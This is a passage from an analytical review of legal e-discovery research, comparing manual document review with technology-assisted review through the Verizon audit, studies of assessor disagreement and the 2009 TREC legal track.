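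His main evidence came from Medlars, a medical search service with over 700,000 documents. Its narrowest searches had 19% recall and 80% precision, nearly the same as the BART result. Its average searches had 58% recall and 50% precision, and its broadest had 89% recall and 20% precision. Users of the broadest searches had to look through 500 to 600 documents, few enough for a lawyer defending a $237 million claim to review.

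There are two reasons to doubt the comparison with Medlars. Blair argued that earlier tests, including the one on Medlars, overstated recall because they used unreliable methods to look for missed documents. Salton acknowledged that Medlars covered all of biomedicine, which makes irrelevant material easier to exclude. The documents in the BART collection all related to the same lawsuit.

Blair also reported that none of the five ranking formulas in STAIRS ordered documents in a way that matched the lawyers' grades to a statistically significant degree. This result reflects the design of STAIRS more than ranking in general. As Salton had noted, STAIRS weighted words using only the documents that a query had already retrieved, so the weights did not reflect how rare a word was in the whole collection. The rankings in the previous section's simulations use the whole collection and also learn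 from each human judgment.

Salton was probably right that the searchers could have found more, but they saw no reason to try. A searcher who believes that recall is already above 75% won't accept hundreds of irrelevant documents to raise it.

Salton also objected that Blair and Maron had recommended having people read each document and assign subject terms to it without comparing this with text searching. He cited a test on 44,000 aerospace documents in which searching titles and abstracts gave 78% recall and 63% precision, while searching terms assigned by human experts gave 56% recall and 74% precision. This objection bears more directly on manual review, although the experts had a harder job than document reviewers because they had to describe each document without knowing what anyone would later ask.

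### The Verizon review

US antitrust authorities can demand documents before they allow a merger, as the Department of Justice did when Verizon, a telephone company, was acquiring its competitor MCI. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2009) used the resulting document review to test manual review.

Verizon collected 2.3 million documents from 83 employees, and removing duplicates left 1.6 million. Over about four months, 225 attorneys reviewed them for responsiveness and privilege, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week. The review cost $13,598,872.61, or $8.50 per document reviewed. Verizon then handed over 176,440 documents, at a review cost of about $77 each.

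About two years later, Roitblat and colleagues drew a random sample of 5,000 documents. Two new teams, each with five experienced reviewers from a company that specialises in this work, coded the whole sample without seeing the original decisions. The original attorneys had marked 488 of these documents responsive. Team A marked 1,209 and Team B marked 1,438. Grossman and Cormack calculated the overlaps from the published counts:

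| Reviews compared | Both marked responsive | At least one marked responsive | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and Team A | 238 | 1,459 | 16.3% |
| Original and Team B | 263 | 1,663 | 15.8% |
| Team A and Team B | 580 | 2,067 | 28.1% |

In the same counts, 2,206 documents were marked responsive in at least one of the three reviews, but only 152 of them, or 7%, were marked responsive in all three.

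The original review and the new teams disagreed partly because the new teams marked more documents responsive. Even if Team A had marked all 488 documents that the original review marked responsive, its 721 additional ones would have limited the overlap to 40%. But this explains little of the disagreement between Teams A and B, which marked similar numbers of documents and could have reached an overlap of 84%. Other research examines why reviewers of the same documents differ so much.

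Roitblat and colleagues relied mainly on a measure that gives higher figures, the share of all documents on which two reviews made the same decision. Team A agreed with the original review on 75.6% of the sample and Team B on 72.0%. As with accuracy, most of this agreement comes from obviously non-responsive documents. A team that marked nothing responsive would have agreed with the original review 90.2% of the time.

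### The same teams against two gold standards

Manual review appears to perform very poorly if the original production is treated as correct. Team A found 48.8% of the responsive documents and Team B found 53.9%. (Grossman and Cormack's table lists 52.9% for Team B, but 263 out of 488 is 53.9%.) Both teams had a precision below 20%.

Roitblat and colleagues also had a senior lawyer, Patrick Oot, settle the 1,487 documents on which the two new teams disagreed. Oot, a litigator at Verizon and a co-author of the study, knew the merger well but had not taken part in the original review and didn't see its decisions. He sided with Team A on 796 documents and Team B on 691, and judged about a quarter of the disputed documents responsive. With the 580 that both teams had marked responsive, this made 955 responsive documents, almost twice as many as in the original review.

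Grossman and Cormack treated this adjudicated set as the gold standard and scored the teams again. The original production can be scored in the same way:

| Review | Recall against original production | Precision against original production | Recall against adjudicated set | Precision against adjudicated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 48.8% | 19.7% | 77.1% | 60.9% |
| Team B | 53.9% | 18.3% | 83.6% | 55.5% |
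| Original production | – | – | 22.6% | 44.3% |
| System C (software) | 45.8% | 27.1% | – | – |
| System D (software) | 52.7% | 29.5% | – | – |

Each team's decisions were the same in the left and right halves of the table, but F1 rose from 28.0% to 68.0% for Team A and from 27.3% to 66.7% for Team B. Under both standards, Team A had higher precision and F1, and Team B had higher recall.

The higher scores are inflated, however, because the two teams' own decisions supplied much of the standard used to judge them. Oot reviewed only the documents on which the teams disagreed, so nobody corrected mistakes that both teams made. The 580 documents that both teams had marked responsive were automatically counted as responsive. They made up 61% of the adjudicated set and so contributed 61 percentage points to each team's recall.

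The original production's recall of 22.6% is unfair in the opposite direction. The original attorneys had marked 139 documents responsive that both new teams rejected, and these counted as the original attorneys' errors although Oot never looked at them. A large part of the difference must still come from the original attorneys either overlooking many responsive documents or reading the government's request much more narrowly than the later reviewers did. But the recall figure does not show that the $13.6 million review missed three quarters of what it should have found.

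### Why the software comparison is inconclusive

Two companies that sold electronic discovery services volunteered to classify all 1.8 million documents that Roitblat and colleagues could extract from Verizon's database. Their systems had about the same recall as the human teams and clearly higher precision when measured against the original production. F1 was 34.1% for System C and 37.8% for System D, 6 to 11 percentage points higher than for the human teams.

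System C had the lowest recall, which contradicts Roitblat and colleagues' conclusion that the software was at least as accurate as a human re-review "on every measure". Their broader argument is that if lawyers accept manual review as reasonable, and software agrees with a manual review as closely as a second group of reviewers does, then the software should count as reasonable too. This argument doesn't require knowing which documents were truly responsive.

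One possible objection is that the systems looked better only because they were choosier. They marked 16% to 17% of the collection responsive, closer to the original attorneys' 9.5% than the 24% and 29% that the human teams marked in the sample. Roitblat and colleagues addressed this with d′, a measure from signal detection theory that separates the ability to tell two kinds of documents apart from the general readiness to mark them responsive. It converts two rates into positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other:

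d′ = z(share of responsive documents marked responsive) − z(share of non-responsive documents marked responsive)

A reviewer who guesses scores zero. The scores calculated from the published counts are about 0.76 for Team A, 0.74 for Team B, 1.03 for System C and 1.19 for System D. The software therefore didn't score higher simply because it marked fewer documents.

But the main problem is that d′ is still calculated as if the original production were correct. Replacing the original production with the adjudicated set raised the human teams' F1 by about 40 points, several times the software's lead. Grossman and Cormack therefore considered the comparison inconclusive, even though they were arguing for technology-assisted review. The software might have kept or lost its lead if it had been scored against the adjudicated set.

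Scoring the software against the adjudicated set would not have settled the matter, because one of the two companies had used the adjudicated decisions to help build its classifications and would have had an advantage. Using those decisions may even have lowered its score against the original production, since a system that copied Oot's broader reading would have marked many documents that the original attorneys had rejected. The published counts compare the other company's system only with the original production.

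The BART and Verizon audits produced similar F1 scores for different reasons, so the similarity means very little and is a poor basis for combining them. Grossman and Cormack calculated an average F1 of 28.0% for the BART searches and called it remarkably similar to the manual teams' scores against Verizon's original production. The BART searchers found few documents, but the lawyers who had asked for them judged most of them relevant. The Verizon teams marked many documents, over 80% of which the original attorneys had rejected.

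Both audits used real working documents, including their euphemisms and misspellings, and the original Verizon attorneys faced a government deadline with a merger at stake. An experiment with invented requests can't easily reproduce these conditions. But people involved in the cases set the gold standards. In San Francisco they were two defence lawyers, and at Verizon they were the original attorneys or a company litigator who settled other reviewers' disputes. An outside expert could have judged a fresh random sample without knowing how anyone else had coded it. This would have removed the advantage that Teams A and B had under adjudication, although another expert might have judged relevance differently.

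## Why reviewers disagree

Two teams of experienced reviewers coded the same 5,000 Verizon documents, and their overlap was only 28%. Perhaps reasonable people could read the government's request in several ways, or at least one team made many mistakes.

Whether disagreements reflect mistakes or differences of opinion matters because measuring recall requires a right answer about which documents are responsive. If responsiveness is a matter of opinion, a review could have 60% recall by one lawyer's reading and 85% by another's, and neither figure would be the true one. If most disagreements are mistakes, someone can find and count them and show that one review is better than another.

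### Three readings of the same topics

The best-known measurements of disagreement come from outside the law. Ellen Voorhees of NIST, the institute that runs TREC, studied 49 search topics from its 1995 exercise. Each topic's author had already judged documents for it, and two other assessors rejudged a sample. All were professionals in information retrieval. According to Grossman and Cormack, the overlap was 42% between the topic's author and one of the other assessors, 49% between the author and the second, and 43% between the two other assessors. Each pair therefore disagreed about more documents than they both judged relevant.

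These figures are somewhat high because the sample left out many documents that only a second assessor would have accepted. It included about 91% of the documents that the topic's author had judged relevant but only 14% of the rest. Webber, Chandar and Carterette (2012), in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, scaled the sample up to all the judged documents, which lowered the topic author's overlaps with the other two assessors to about 30% and 35%.

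Voorhees suggested that search software had a practical ceiling of about 65% precision at 65% recall. She reasoned that a trained person who reads the written topic agrees with its author only this well, so nobody should expect more from a program. But software that learns from the author's own labels can pick up preferences that the author never wrote down. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, note that published methods of this kind have gone well past the ceiling. However, the software learns one person's view, which other assessors may not share.

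*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) repeated Voorhees's test with two new assessors per topic on a 2019 TREC collection, and agreement was again low. The best search systems scored so well that the test could no longer distinguish them from the human assessors. An even higher score on that collection may only mean that a system has adapted to the official assessor's preferences.

### Why comparisons can survive

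Voorhees mainly wanted to know whether the choice of assessor changed which search system scored best. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), she ranked the same systems using different assessors' judgments and found that the order hardly changed. The rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.938, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. On average, two rankings disagreed about the order of roughly 3% of pairs of systems.

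An invented example shows how this is possible. One assessor finds 100 responsive documents in a collection. A second accepts 60 of them, rejects 40 and adds 30 others, which gives an overlap of 60/130, or 46%. Two programs search the collection:

| | By the first assessor's labels | By the second assessor's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents | 100 | 90 |
| Found by program X | 80 (80% recall) | 60 (67% recall) |
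| Found by program Y | 60 (60% recall) | 45 (50% recall) |

Both programs lose a sixth of their recall and X stays ahead, because the second assessor's changes don't depend on which program found a document. In its slides, NIST calls the absolute score "not meaningful" and emphasises comparisons on the same collection.

That is little help to a lawyer who has to tell a court how much a review found, which is an absolute score. Comparisons can also fail if an assessor's habits favour one of the methods. For example, an assessor who only looks for keywords will favour a program that does the same. Webber, Chandar and Carterette warn that the risk may be greater when people did much of the work behind a result, because the score then depends partly on whether the assessor agrees with them. In the 2009 TREC legal track, the results changed dramatically after senior lawyers corrected the first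 labels. Tests of manual against technology-assisted review always involve a lot of human judgment, so Voorhees's reassuring result may not apply to them.

### Football dues and shredding

The 2009 legal track also produced the main evidence that reviewers simply make mistakes. Law students and contract lawyers did the first-pass review, coding about 7,000 Enron documents for each of seven invented production requests. For each request, a subject-matter expert wrote the reviewers' guidelines. Participating teams could appeal any coding decision, and the expert ruled on the appeals.

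In their 2011 article, Grossman and Cormack looked at the two least technical requests, one about destroying or keeping documents and the other about football and gambling on it. They took the 211 documents that professional reviewers had marked non-responsive, but that a team using TAR and then the expert had marked responsive. They sorted the reviewers' errors into three kinds:

| Kind of error | Document destruction | Football | Total | Published share |
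|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inarguable | 98 | 39 | 137 | 65% |
| Misreading of the guidelines | 56 | 11 | 67 | 31% |
| Debatable | 6 | 1 | 7 | 4% |

(By these counts, the last two shares are closer to 32% and 3%.)

One of the inarguable errors was rejecting an email with the subject "FFL Dues", which read, "You owe $80 for fantasy football. When can you pay?" The request explicitly named fantasy football, so the rejection is hard to defend. In another email, the sender said they would be "shredding" until 11am. The word is also snowboarding slang, but at Enron in January 2002 it more likely meant shredding paper.

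Grossman and Cormack suggest that reviewers may mislabel a document because of fatigue, inattention, poor comprehension or hitting the wrong key, but the label alone doesn't show which of these caused the error. They also suspect that reviewers would do worse on a full collection, where responsive documents are rarer than in TREC's sample. They did not test this, and the study they cite on rare targets was about visual search.

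The misreadings are harder to classify as mistakes. Grossman and Cormack put a document in this group if a reviewer could reasonably have rejected it on some reading of the request, but not on the expert's reading in the guidelines. Examples include an automatic warning that a mailbox was nearly full, which the expert counted as being about deletion, and an email from someone leaving early for a stepson's football game. Reasonable people who had seen only the request could have disagreed about the misread and debatable documents, which together make up 74 of the 211, or 35%.

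### The case for a right answer

Some lawyers argued that reviewers disagree too often for a gold standard to be possible. They could point to a study by Barnett and Godjevac of seven separate reviews of the same documents, in which any two reviews agreed on 66% to 85% of decisions. Grossman and Cormack (2012) responded in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* with a game in which they asked eleven well-known people in the field, mostly lawyers and judges, to decide without a ruler which of 25 drawings of the letter T were taller than they were wide.

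The eleven players gave nine different answers, and one scored 96% while another scored 48%. Yet every T had a correct answer, since its height and width always differed by more than 5%. The game shows that people can disagree widely about a matter of fact. To examine whether responsiveness is a matter of fact, Grossman and Cormack went back to the TREC documents, this time for all seven requests.

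First-pass reviewers had coded about 49,000 documents, and the teams had appealed 2,976 of the decisions. The experts upheld 2,652 of these appeals, or 89%. Grossman and Cormack sampled up to 50 successful appeals in each direction for each request, roughly 620 documents in all. One of them read each document with the request and the guidelines, then classified it as clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive or arguable. They expected to find mostly arguable documents, but found very few:

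| First-pass label | Expert's ruling | Expert clearly right | Arguable | Expert clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-responsive | Responsive | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Responsive | Non-responsive | 89% | 3% | 8% |

The share of arguable documents varied by request. Among documents whose non-responsive label was overturned by experts, 20% of those about prepay transactions were arguable, but none of those about energy schedules were.

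Grossman and Cormack estimated that only 0.45% of all the coded documents, or about 220, were arguable. The percentage looks especially small because most of the coded documents were plainly irrelevant. But the number of arguable documents is still less than 5% of the number of responsive documents in the final gold standard, which was roughly 4,900.

### Who classified the errors, and which ones

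Grossman and Cormack were not independent judges of these documents. Grossman had been the expert for the request about document destruction, and Cormack had been on the TAR team whose football results supplied part of the 2011 sample. For each of the 211 documents, either Grossman or Cormack's team had already taken the position that the reviewer was wrong. They acknowledged this lack of independence in 2012 and published the documents so that others could check.

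Cormack also classified 100 of the documents that Grossman had ruled on. He thought her ruling was clearly wrong on one and considered nine others arguable. Grossman then judged these ten again without seeing any earlier labels. She repeated her ruling on five, called two arguable and reversed herself on three, now agreeing with the first-pass reviewer she had overruled. These were the ten most doubtful documents out of 100, so her overall error rate was surely much lower than on these ten.

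The choice of documents is a more serious problem. Webber, Chandar and Carterette object that the teams appealed only decisions they considered inarguable errors, so an analysis of appeals would naturally find inarguable errors. Grossman and Cormack counter that each step of the selection favoured controversial documents. They are right about the first step, because TREC had deliberately sampled many documents on which the teams disagreed.

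The later steps probably worked the other way. A team has little reason to appeal if it expects to lose, and an 89% success rate suggests that the teams chose their cases well. Grossman and Cormack then left out the 324 failed appeals, in which a competent team disagreed with the reviewer but the expert sided with the reviewer. Those appeals are likely to include debatable documents. *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (2011), an earlier version of the article, gives counts showing that only 23 of 43 appeals against a "responsive" label succeeded on the football request. The analysis excluded the other 20 documents.

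The bias may be modest, because the two teams studied in the 2011 article had appealed most of their disagreements with the reviewers. There is good evidence that when an expert overrules a first-pass reviewer on appeal, the reviewer has usually made a mistake. The evidence is much weaker that any disagreement between two reviewers, as at Verizon, usually comes from a mistake by one of them.

Review quality can be measured in practice without settling why reviewers disagree. In legal discovery, one senior lawyer supervises the review and certifies the response, so that lawyer's reading can serve as the standard. In the talk *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, Webber (2012) concludes that a reviewer who departs from this reading has made an error, not merely disagreed. Recall then has a definite meaning, but only relative to that lawyer's reading, and the opponent who wrote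 the request may have meant something else.

### Which documents people disagree about

Webber, Chandar and Carterette looked for a pattern in the disagreements without asking anyone to classify them. For Voorhees's topics and some from a later TREC exercise, they combined each document's rankings from all the competing search systems into a single rank.

When an assessor had marked a document relevant, a second assessor almost always agreed if the systems had ranked it high, but was about as likely to reject it as to accept it if they had ranked it low. The pattern reversed for documents marked non-relevant, and second assessors mostly disagreed about the few that the systems had ranked near the top. The strength of the effect varied a lot between topics.

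The higher rate of disagreement about low-ranked documents marked relevant could reflect honest differences over borderline cases, but carelessness alone could also produce it. Suppose two assessors each get 1% of their labels wrong at random, and 10 of 1,000 low-ranked documents are relevant. The first assessor marks about 20 relevant, half of them by mistake, and the second rejects about half of the 20. If 500 of 1,000 high-ranked documents are relevant, the second assessor rejects only about 2% of those the first marked relevant.

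Reviewer disagreement matters for document review because a team that has found the easy documents and wants to raise its recall from 75% to 90% has to look further down the ranking, where a second reviewer is most likely to overturn a responsive label. However, the tests used general search topics, not production requests.

### Longer instructions

If unclear requests cause much of the disagreement, better instructions should reduce it. Webber, Toth and Desamito tested this in *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement* (2012), using the TREC request about document destruction. Toth and Desamito, then high school students on an internship, reviewed one batch of documents with only the one-sentence request and another with the expert's five pages of guidelines, which she had written after dozens of hours of discussion with the TREC teams. Each batch held about 234 documents, half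 of them responsive, and most had been appealed by teams.

Webber's talk gives the results as Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the invented review from the first section, which found 80 of 100 responsive documents, 99.4% of the reviewers' decisions matched the gold standard. Chance alone would give 97.8% agreement, so kappa is 0.72.

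At the end, the two students also went through both batches again together:

| Labels compared | Request only | Five-page guidelines | Request batch, reviewed jointly | Guidelines batch, reviewed jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two students | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Desamito and the official labels | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Toth and the official labels | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

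The guidelines did not significantly change how well the two students' labels matched the official ones. One student's agreement rose and the other's fell. In an earlier, smaller pilot on another request, agreement was slightly lower when reviewers had detailed instructions, though this could have been chance.

The experiment could detect only a large effect. Webber had calculated that 215 documents per batch would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in kappa of 0.23, so a real improvement of 0.10 could easily have gone undetected. The experiment also involved only two people and one request.

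The result weakens both sides of the dispute over opinion and error. If vague requests were the main problem, replacing one sentence with five pages of guidelines should have helped. But the result also weakens the claim that a careful reader of the guidelines will arrive at the expert's answer. Webber wonders whether experts can't put their idea of relevance fully into writing, or whether reviewers can't keep so many rules in mind.

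In the joint review, the students agreed with each other almost perfectly after discussing the documents, but their kappa with the official labels was still below 0.7. Only Desamito's labels had moved significantly closer to the official ones, and Webber suspects that she had simply adopted Toth's view. A manager who saw only that the two reviewers agreed on nearly everything would have trusted them far too much.

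### Legal training

By Webber's figures, kappa between the different Verizon reviews was 0.15 to 0.24, lower than the 0.45 to 0.51 among Voorhees's assessors. The Verizon results don't support the common assumption among lawyers that they judge responsiveness better than other people and that results like Voorhees's therefore don't apply to them.

Wang's *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery* compares how four law students and four students of library and information science judged documents from the TREC legal track. With the same guidelines and very little training, the two groups were equally accurate on relevant documents. Wang and Soergel's *A user study of relevance judgments for E-discovery* (2010) reports the same result, and adds that the library students did slightly worse on non-relevant documents and that both groups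 worked at about the same speed. Speed varied far more between individuals than between the groups.

Webber's high school students also did well, with kappas of 0.56 and 0.64 against the official labels when they used the guidelines, compared with 0.32 for the professional reviewers on the same request. This comparison is rough because kappa depends on the share of documents that are responsive, which was half for the students and about 3% for the professionals.

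More legal experience may not help much either. In *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence*, Roegiest and McNulty had nine lawyers look for five kinds of risky clause in 50 company contracts. The lawyers mostly agreed on where the relevant passages were, and did so more than assessors in other studies. They agreed less on where each passage began and ended. Lawyers with more experience of this work did not differ strongly from those with less.

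## Head-to-head tests of people and software

Because reviewers disagree so often, a fair test of people against software has to give both the same request and documents, and score them against the same gold standard. The 2009 TREC legal track came close, although its organisers meant to compare search teams with one another, not with manual review. Later writers have argued mostly about how much can be concluded from its data.

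### The 2009 exercise

The collection came from the mailboxes of about 150 Enron employees. Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues report in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* that it held 569,034 messages with 278,757 attachments. (Grossman and Cormack count 836,165 documents, slightly fewer than the sum of these figures.) The organisers wrote a complaint for an imaginary securities fraud case and seven related production requests. Eleven teams, eight of them commercial, submitted 24 entries. They could use any mix of software and human work, but each entry had to sort the whole collection into responsive and non-responsive documents.

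A team could spend up to ten hours questioning the subject-matter expert for its request before submitting its results, though most teams spent less than five.

The organisers could not check 850,000 documents for seven requests, so they took samples. They grouped the messages by which teams had submitted them as responsive, and sampled some groups far more heavily than others. For the request about prepay transactions, they drew 802 of the 6,063 messages that at least one team had submitted, but only 1,927 of the 562,971 that no team had. When they scaled the sample up, each sampled message that a team had submitted represented about eight messages on average, and each one that no team had submitted represented 292.

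The samples averaged 7,041 documents. Two professional review firms did the first-pass review for three requests, and 48 volunteers, mostly law students, did it for the other four. The reviewers could consult the expert. When teams appealed a decision, they gave the expert written reasons, and any decision nobody appealed counted as correct.

### Two teams against the reviewers

In 2011, Grossman and Cormack scored the first-pass reviewers as if they had been another competing team. They scaled up the reviewers' original labels to estimate how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection, and used the labels after appeals as the gold standard. They compared the reviewers with two teams that used software, H5 and the University of Waterloo.

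H5, a San Francisco company, wrote many narrow search queries. Each caught only a few documents, nearly all of them responsive, and together they were supposed to catch most of what the request covered. The company tested and refined the queries on samples, and its staff read 20,000 documents. It declined to say how many hours this took.

H5 had done well in the 2008 exercise, and Cormack wanted to see whether a quite different method could match its results. His Waterloo team first used keyword searches to find and label about 12,500 documents for four requests, at 22 seconds each. The team then trained a spam filter on these labels and used it to rank the remaining documents, much as in continuous active learning. They read about 50,000 more documents from the top of the rankings, at three seconds each. The work took 118 hours, and a person looked at every document that Waterloo submitted.

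| Request | Software-assisted team | First-pass reviewers | Documents the team read | Recall: team / reviewers | Precision: team / reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | Waterloo | Volunteers | 6,145 | 77.8% / 75.6% | 91.2% / 5.0% |
| Accounting rule | Waterloo | Volunteers | 12,646 | 67.3% / 79.9% | 88.4% / 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | Professionals | 4,369 | 86.5% / 25.2% | 69.2% / 12.5% |
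| Document destruction | H5 | Professionals | 20,000 | 76.2% / 36.9% | 84.4% / 25.5% |
| Football | Waterloo | Professionals | 34,446 | 76.1% / 79.0% | 90.7% / 89.0% |
| Average | | | 15,521 | 76.7% / 59.3% | 84.7% / 31.7% |

The teams read an average of 1.9% of the collection. Their precision was far higher than the reviewers' on every request except the one about football, where the two sides tied. Average F1 was 80.0% for the teams and 36.0% for the reviewers.

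The results for recall were less clear. The teams had much higher recall on the forecasts and document destruction requests, but the differences on the other three were small enough to be due to chance, and two of those favoured the reviewers. The average gap of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant either. Grossman and Cormack therefore had strong evidence that the teams achieved higher precision with much less reading, but only weak evidence that they achieved higher recall.

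The teams were also aiming for a high F1, as the rules told them to, and not for the highest possible recall.

### How a small error rate ruins precision

A precision of 5% sounds as if the volunteers on the prepay request were labelling at random, but they got the great majority of messages right. The official scores count an email together with its attachments as one message, and an estimated 1,524 of the 569,034 messages were responsive. The rest follows from the reviewers' recall and precision:

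- They would have found 75.6% of 1,524 responsive messages, which is 1,152.
- If those were only 5% of everything they marked responsive, they would have marked 1,152 / 0.05 = 23,040 messages.
- Of these, 23,040 − 1,152 = 21,888 were false positives.
- The collection held 567,510 non-responsive messages, so the false-positive rate was 21,888 / 567,510, or 3.9%.

The reviewers would therefore have labelled over 96% of the non-responsive messages correctly. Their precision was low because there were 372 non-responsive messages for every responsive one. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be 17% if 1% of the messages were responsive and 95% if half were.

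The same calculation for the other requests gives even lower error rates:

| Request | Richness | Reviewers' precision | Reviewers' false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 0.27% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Accounting rule | 0.67% | 26.7% | 1.5% |
| Financial forecasts | 0.30% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Document destruction | 0.56% | 25.5% | 0.6% |
| Football | 1.49% | 89.0% | 0.15% |

This arithmetic may also explain why the software-assisted teams did so well. Their reviewers never saw most of the non-responsive documents, so they couldn't mislabel them. Waterloo read 6,145 documents for the prepay request and excluded about 4,000 from its submission. If its reviewers had wrongly accepted 3.9% of those 4,000, they would have added about 160 false positives, not 22,000. The actual difference is smaller, because non-responsive documents near the top of a ranking resemble responsive ones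 and are harder to reject. Still, a ranking can greatly raise precision even if reviewers are no more accurate.

### The choice of teams

Grossman and Cormack picked the teams H5 and Waterloo because they thought these two were the most likely to beat manual review, and they already knew that each had the best results on its requests. To correct for this selection, they multiplied their p-values by eleven, the number of teams. The differences in precision and F1 remained highly significant.

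That correction accounts for luck, but it doesn't show what a law firm should expect from an ordinary team. On the same five requests, the twelve entries from other teams averaged 38% recall and 44% precision, so they were more precise than the first-pass reviewers but missed more. One of the twelve, which tested searching only selected employees' files, found 3% of the responsive messages and lowered the average recall slightly. The 2011 title says that technology-assisted review "can be" more effective, and the data support that claim but not a stronger one.

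Cormack or Grossman also took part in each of the five comparisons, Cormack on the Waterloo team and Grossman as the expert on document destruction.

### Appeals and heavily weighted messages

Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) give the fullest critique in *Humans Against the Machines*. Two are lawyers, one at the firm Sidley Austin and one at AT&T, and two are consultants on this kind of work. They use TAR in almost all their cases but think its supporters have oversold it.

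One of their objections is that only the teams could appeal, and nobody argued the reviewers' side. The experts also knew that reversing a decision would help a team. H5 and Waterloo appealed between 56% and 98% of their disagreements with the reviewers, while the eleven teams averaged 32%.

Hedin and colleagues found that entries with more appeals gained more from them, with a correlation of 0.86. They point out that this may be innocent, since a team that understands the expert well will do better both in its submission and on appeal. Grossman and Cormack add that the two teams overlooked a few of the reviewers' mistakes, which counted as correct and raised the reviewers' scores.

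The sampling makes the objection more serious than it looks. On the prepay request, each sampled message that no team had submitted represented 292 messages in the estimates, so about 75 of them could account for all 21,888 of the reviewers' false positives. If the expert had wrongly judged ten of those 75 to be nonresponsive, correcting the errors would raise the estimated number of responsive messages from 1,524 to 4,444 and lower Waterloo's recall from 78% to 27%.

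The expert may not have made as many as ten wrong rulings, but quite possibly made a few. In 2012, Grossman and Cormack checked a sample of successful appeals and thought the expert was clearly wrong on 8% of those that had changed a label from responsive to non-responsive. Their check covered all seven requests and did not separate out the heavily weighted messages, so the effect on any one recall figure is unknown. The published margins of error allow for sampling error but not for wrong rulings. Even if every ruling was correct, Waterloo's recall on this request could have been anywhere from 48% to 100%.

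William Webber's *Re-examining the Effectiveness of Manual Review* (2011) measured how much the weighting mattered. According to Keeling and colleagues, Webber calculated that the volunteers' precision on the prepay request rises from 5% to 41% if every sampled document counts equally. The sample was deliberately rich in documents that the teams had submitted, so 41% isn't a better estimate. But the difference shows that much of the volunteers' poor score comes from a small number of labels on messages that no team had submitted.

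The appeals changed the teams' own scores just as much. In their 2017 article, Cormack and Grossman note that the best entries for four requests had an estimated recall below 20% before the appeals and about 80% afterwards. The earlier estimates were low because the reviewers had marked nonresponsive messages as responsive. Waterloo submitted 1,330 messages on the prepay request, so its recall would have been below 6% if all 23,040 messages the reviewers would have marked responsive had counted as responsive.

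Cormack and Grossman say that such a swing can occur with ordinary, competent reviewers who recognise over 70% of responsive documents and wrongly accept far fewer than 1% of non-responsive ones. By the 2011 estimates, however, only the football reviewers met both conditions. The other groups either missed most of the responsive messages or wrongly accepted more than 1% of the non-responsive ones. An expert may have had good reason to overrule them, but they were not a particularly strong example of manual review.

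### Were the reviewers good enough?

Inexperience can't explain the low recall, although Keeling and colleagues put much of the blame on the use of law students. The student volunteers on the first two requests averaged 78% recall, while the professionals on the other three averaged 47%. Professionals missed three quarters of the messages about financial forecasts. The requests differed, so the scores don't show that students are better reviewers.

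Poor supervision is a more convincing explanation. One volunteer on the prepay request marked 64% of a batch of 501 documents as responsive, compared with an average of 9% for other batches. Many of these documents had nothing to do with prepay transactions, and some were about football. The organisers suspected that this person was looking for documents that fitted any of the seven requests, and dropped the whole batch from the official scores.

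Webber tested what better supervision might have done. By Keeling and colleagues' account, he removed reviewers whose share of messages marked responsive was far from the median, and recalculated the results as if more typical reviewers had done their work. Results generally improved on every request except one, where the reviewers had already tied with the software-assisted team. A manager could make this check without knowing the right answers, because the organisers had assigned messages to batches at random and reviewers on the same request should have found roughly similar shares.

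Webber took the exception as a sign that this one review had been properly run. But the football request may also have been easier. The reviewers and Waterloo agreed on it far more than on any other request, with an overlap of 80% compared with 31% for prepay transactions. Another team, a law firm working with a software company, had an F1 of 80% on football but 32% on prepay transactions and 18% on document destruction, a gap that good supervision of the reviewers can't explain.

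### People on the software side

Keeling and colleagues also objected that people had read the documents on the software side too. Nobody can tell how much of Waterloo's 91% precision on the prepay request came from the ranking and how much from readers who removed the program's mistakes. Those readers were researchers trying to win a competition, and they may have been more careful than volunteers working through a batch of 500 documents.

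This is a fair warning to anyone who cites the 2011 article in favour of producing documents that no person has read. It does less damage to the article, which defined technology-assisted review as a combination of human and computer work and said that neither process would have worked without human judgment. Keeling and colleagues overstate their case when they write that only the precision results were statistically significant. The average difference in F1 was also significant, as was the difference in recall on two of the requests.

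They also point out that hardly anyone reviews a whole collection by hand any more. They think a more useful test would compare TAR with people reading the results of keyword searches. The 2009 data can't be used for that comparison because the first-pass reviewers coded samples from the entire collection.

### The 2020 defence of human review

Keeling and colleagues also ran their own experiment, on a legal matter with more than ten million documents. Software trained on 9,359 labelled documents ranked the rest, and the team set a cut-off meant to capture 75% of the responsive ones. First-pass reviewers then read the documents above the cut-off and removed those they thought non-responsive. To check the reviewers, subject-matter experts judged a random sample of 1,602 of these documents without seeing the earlier labels.

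The 2020 article reported that human review had raised precision from 80.69% to 96.4% while lowering recall by only 2.67 percentage points. The 96.4% figure was a mistake. The reviewers had rejected 57 documents in the sample that the experts considered responsive. Those 57 are 3.56% of 1,602, and subtracting that percentage from 100% gives the published figure. But those rejections affect recall, not precision. Calculating precision requires knowing how many of the 1,384 accepted documents were responsive, and the article's table left that entry blank.

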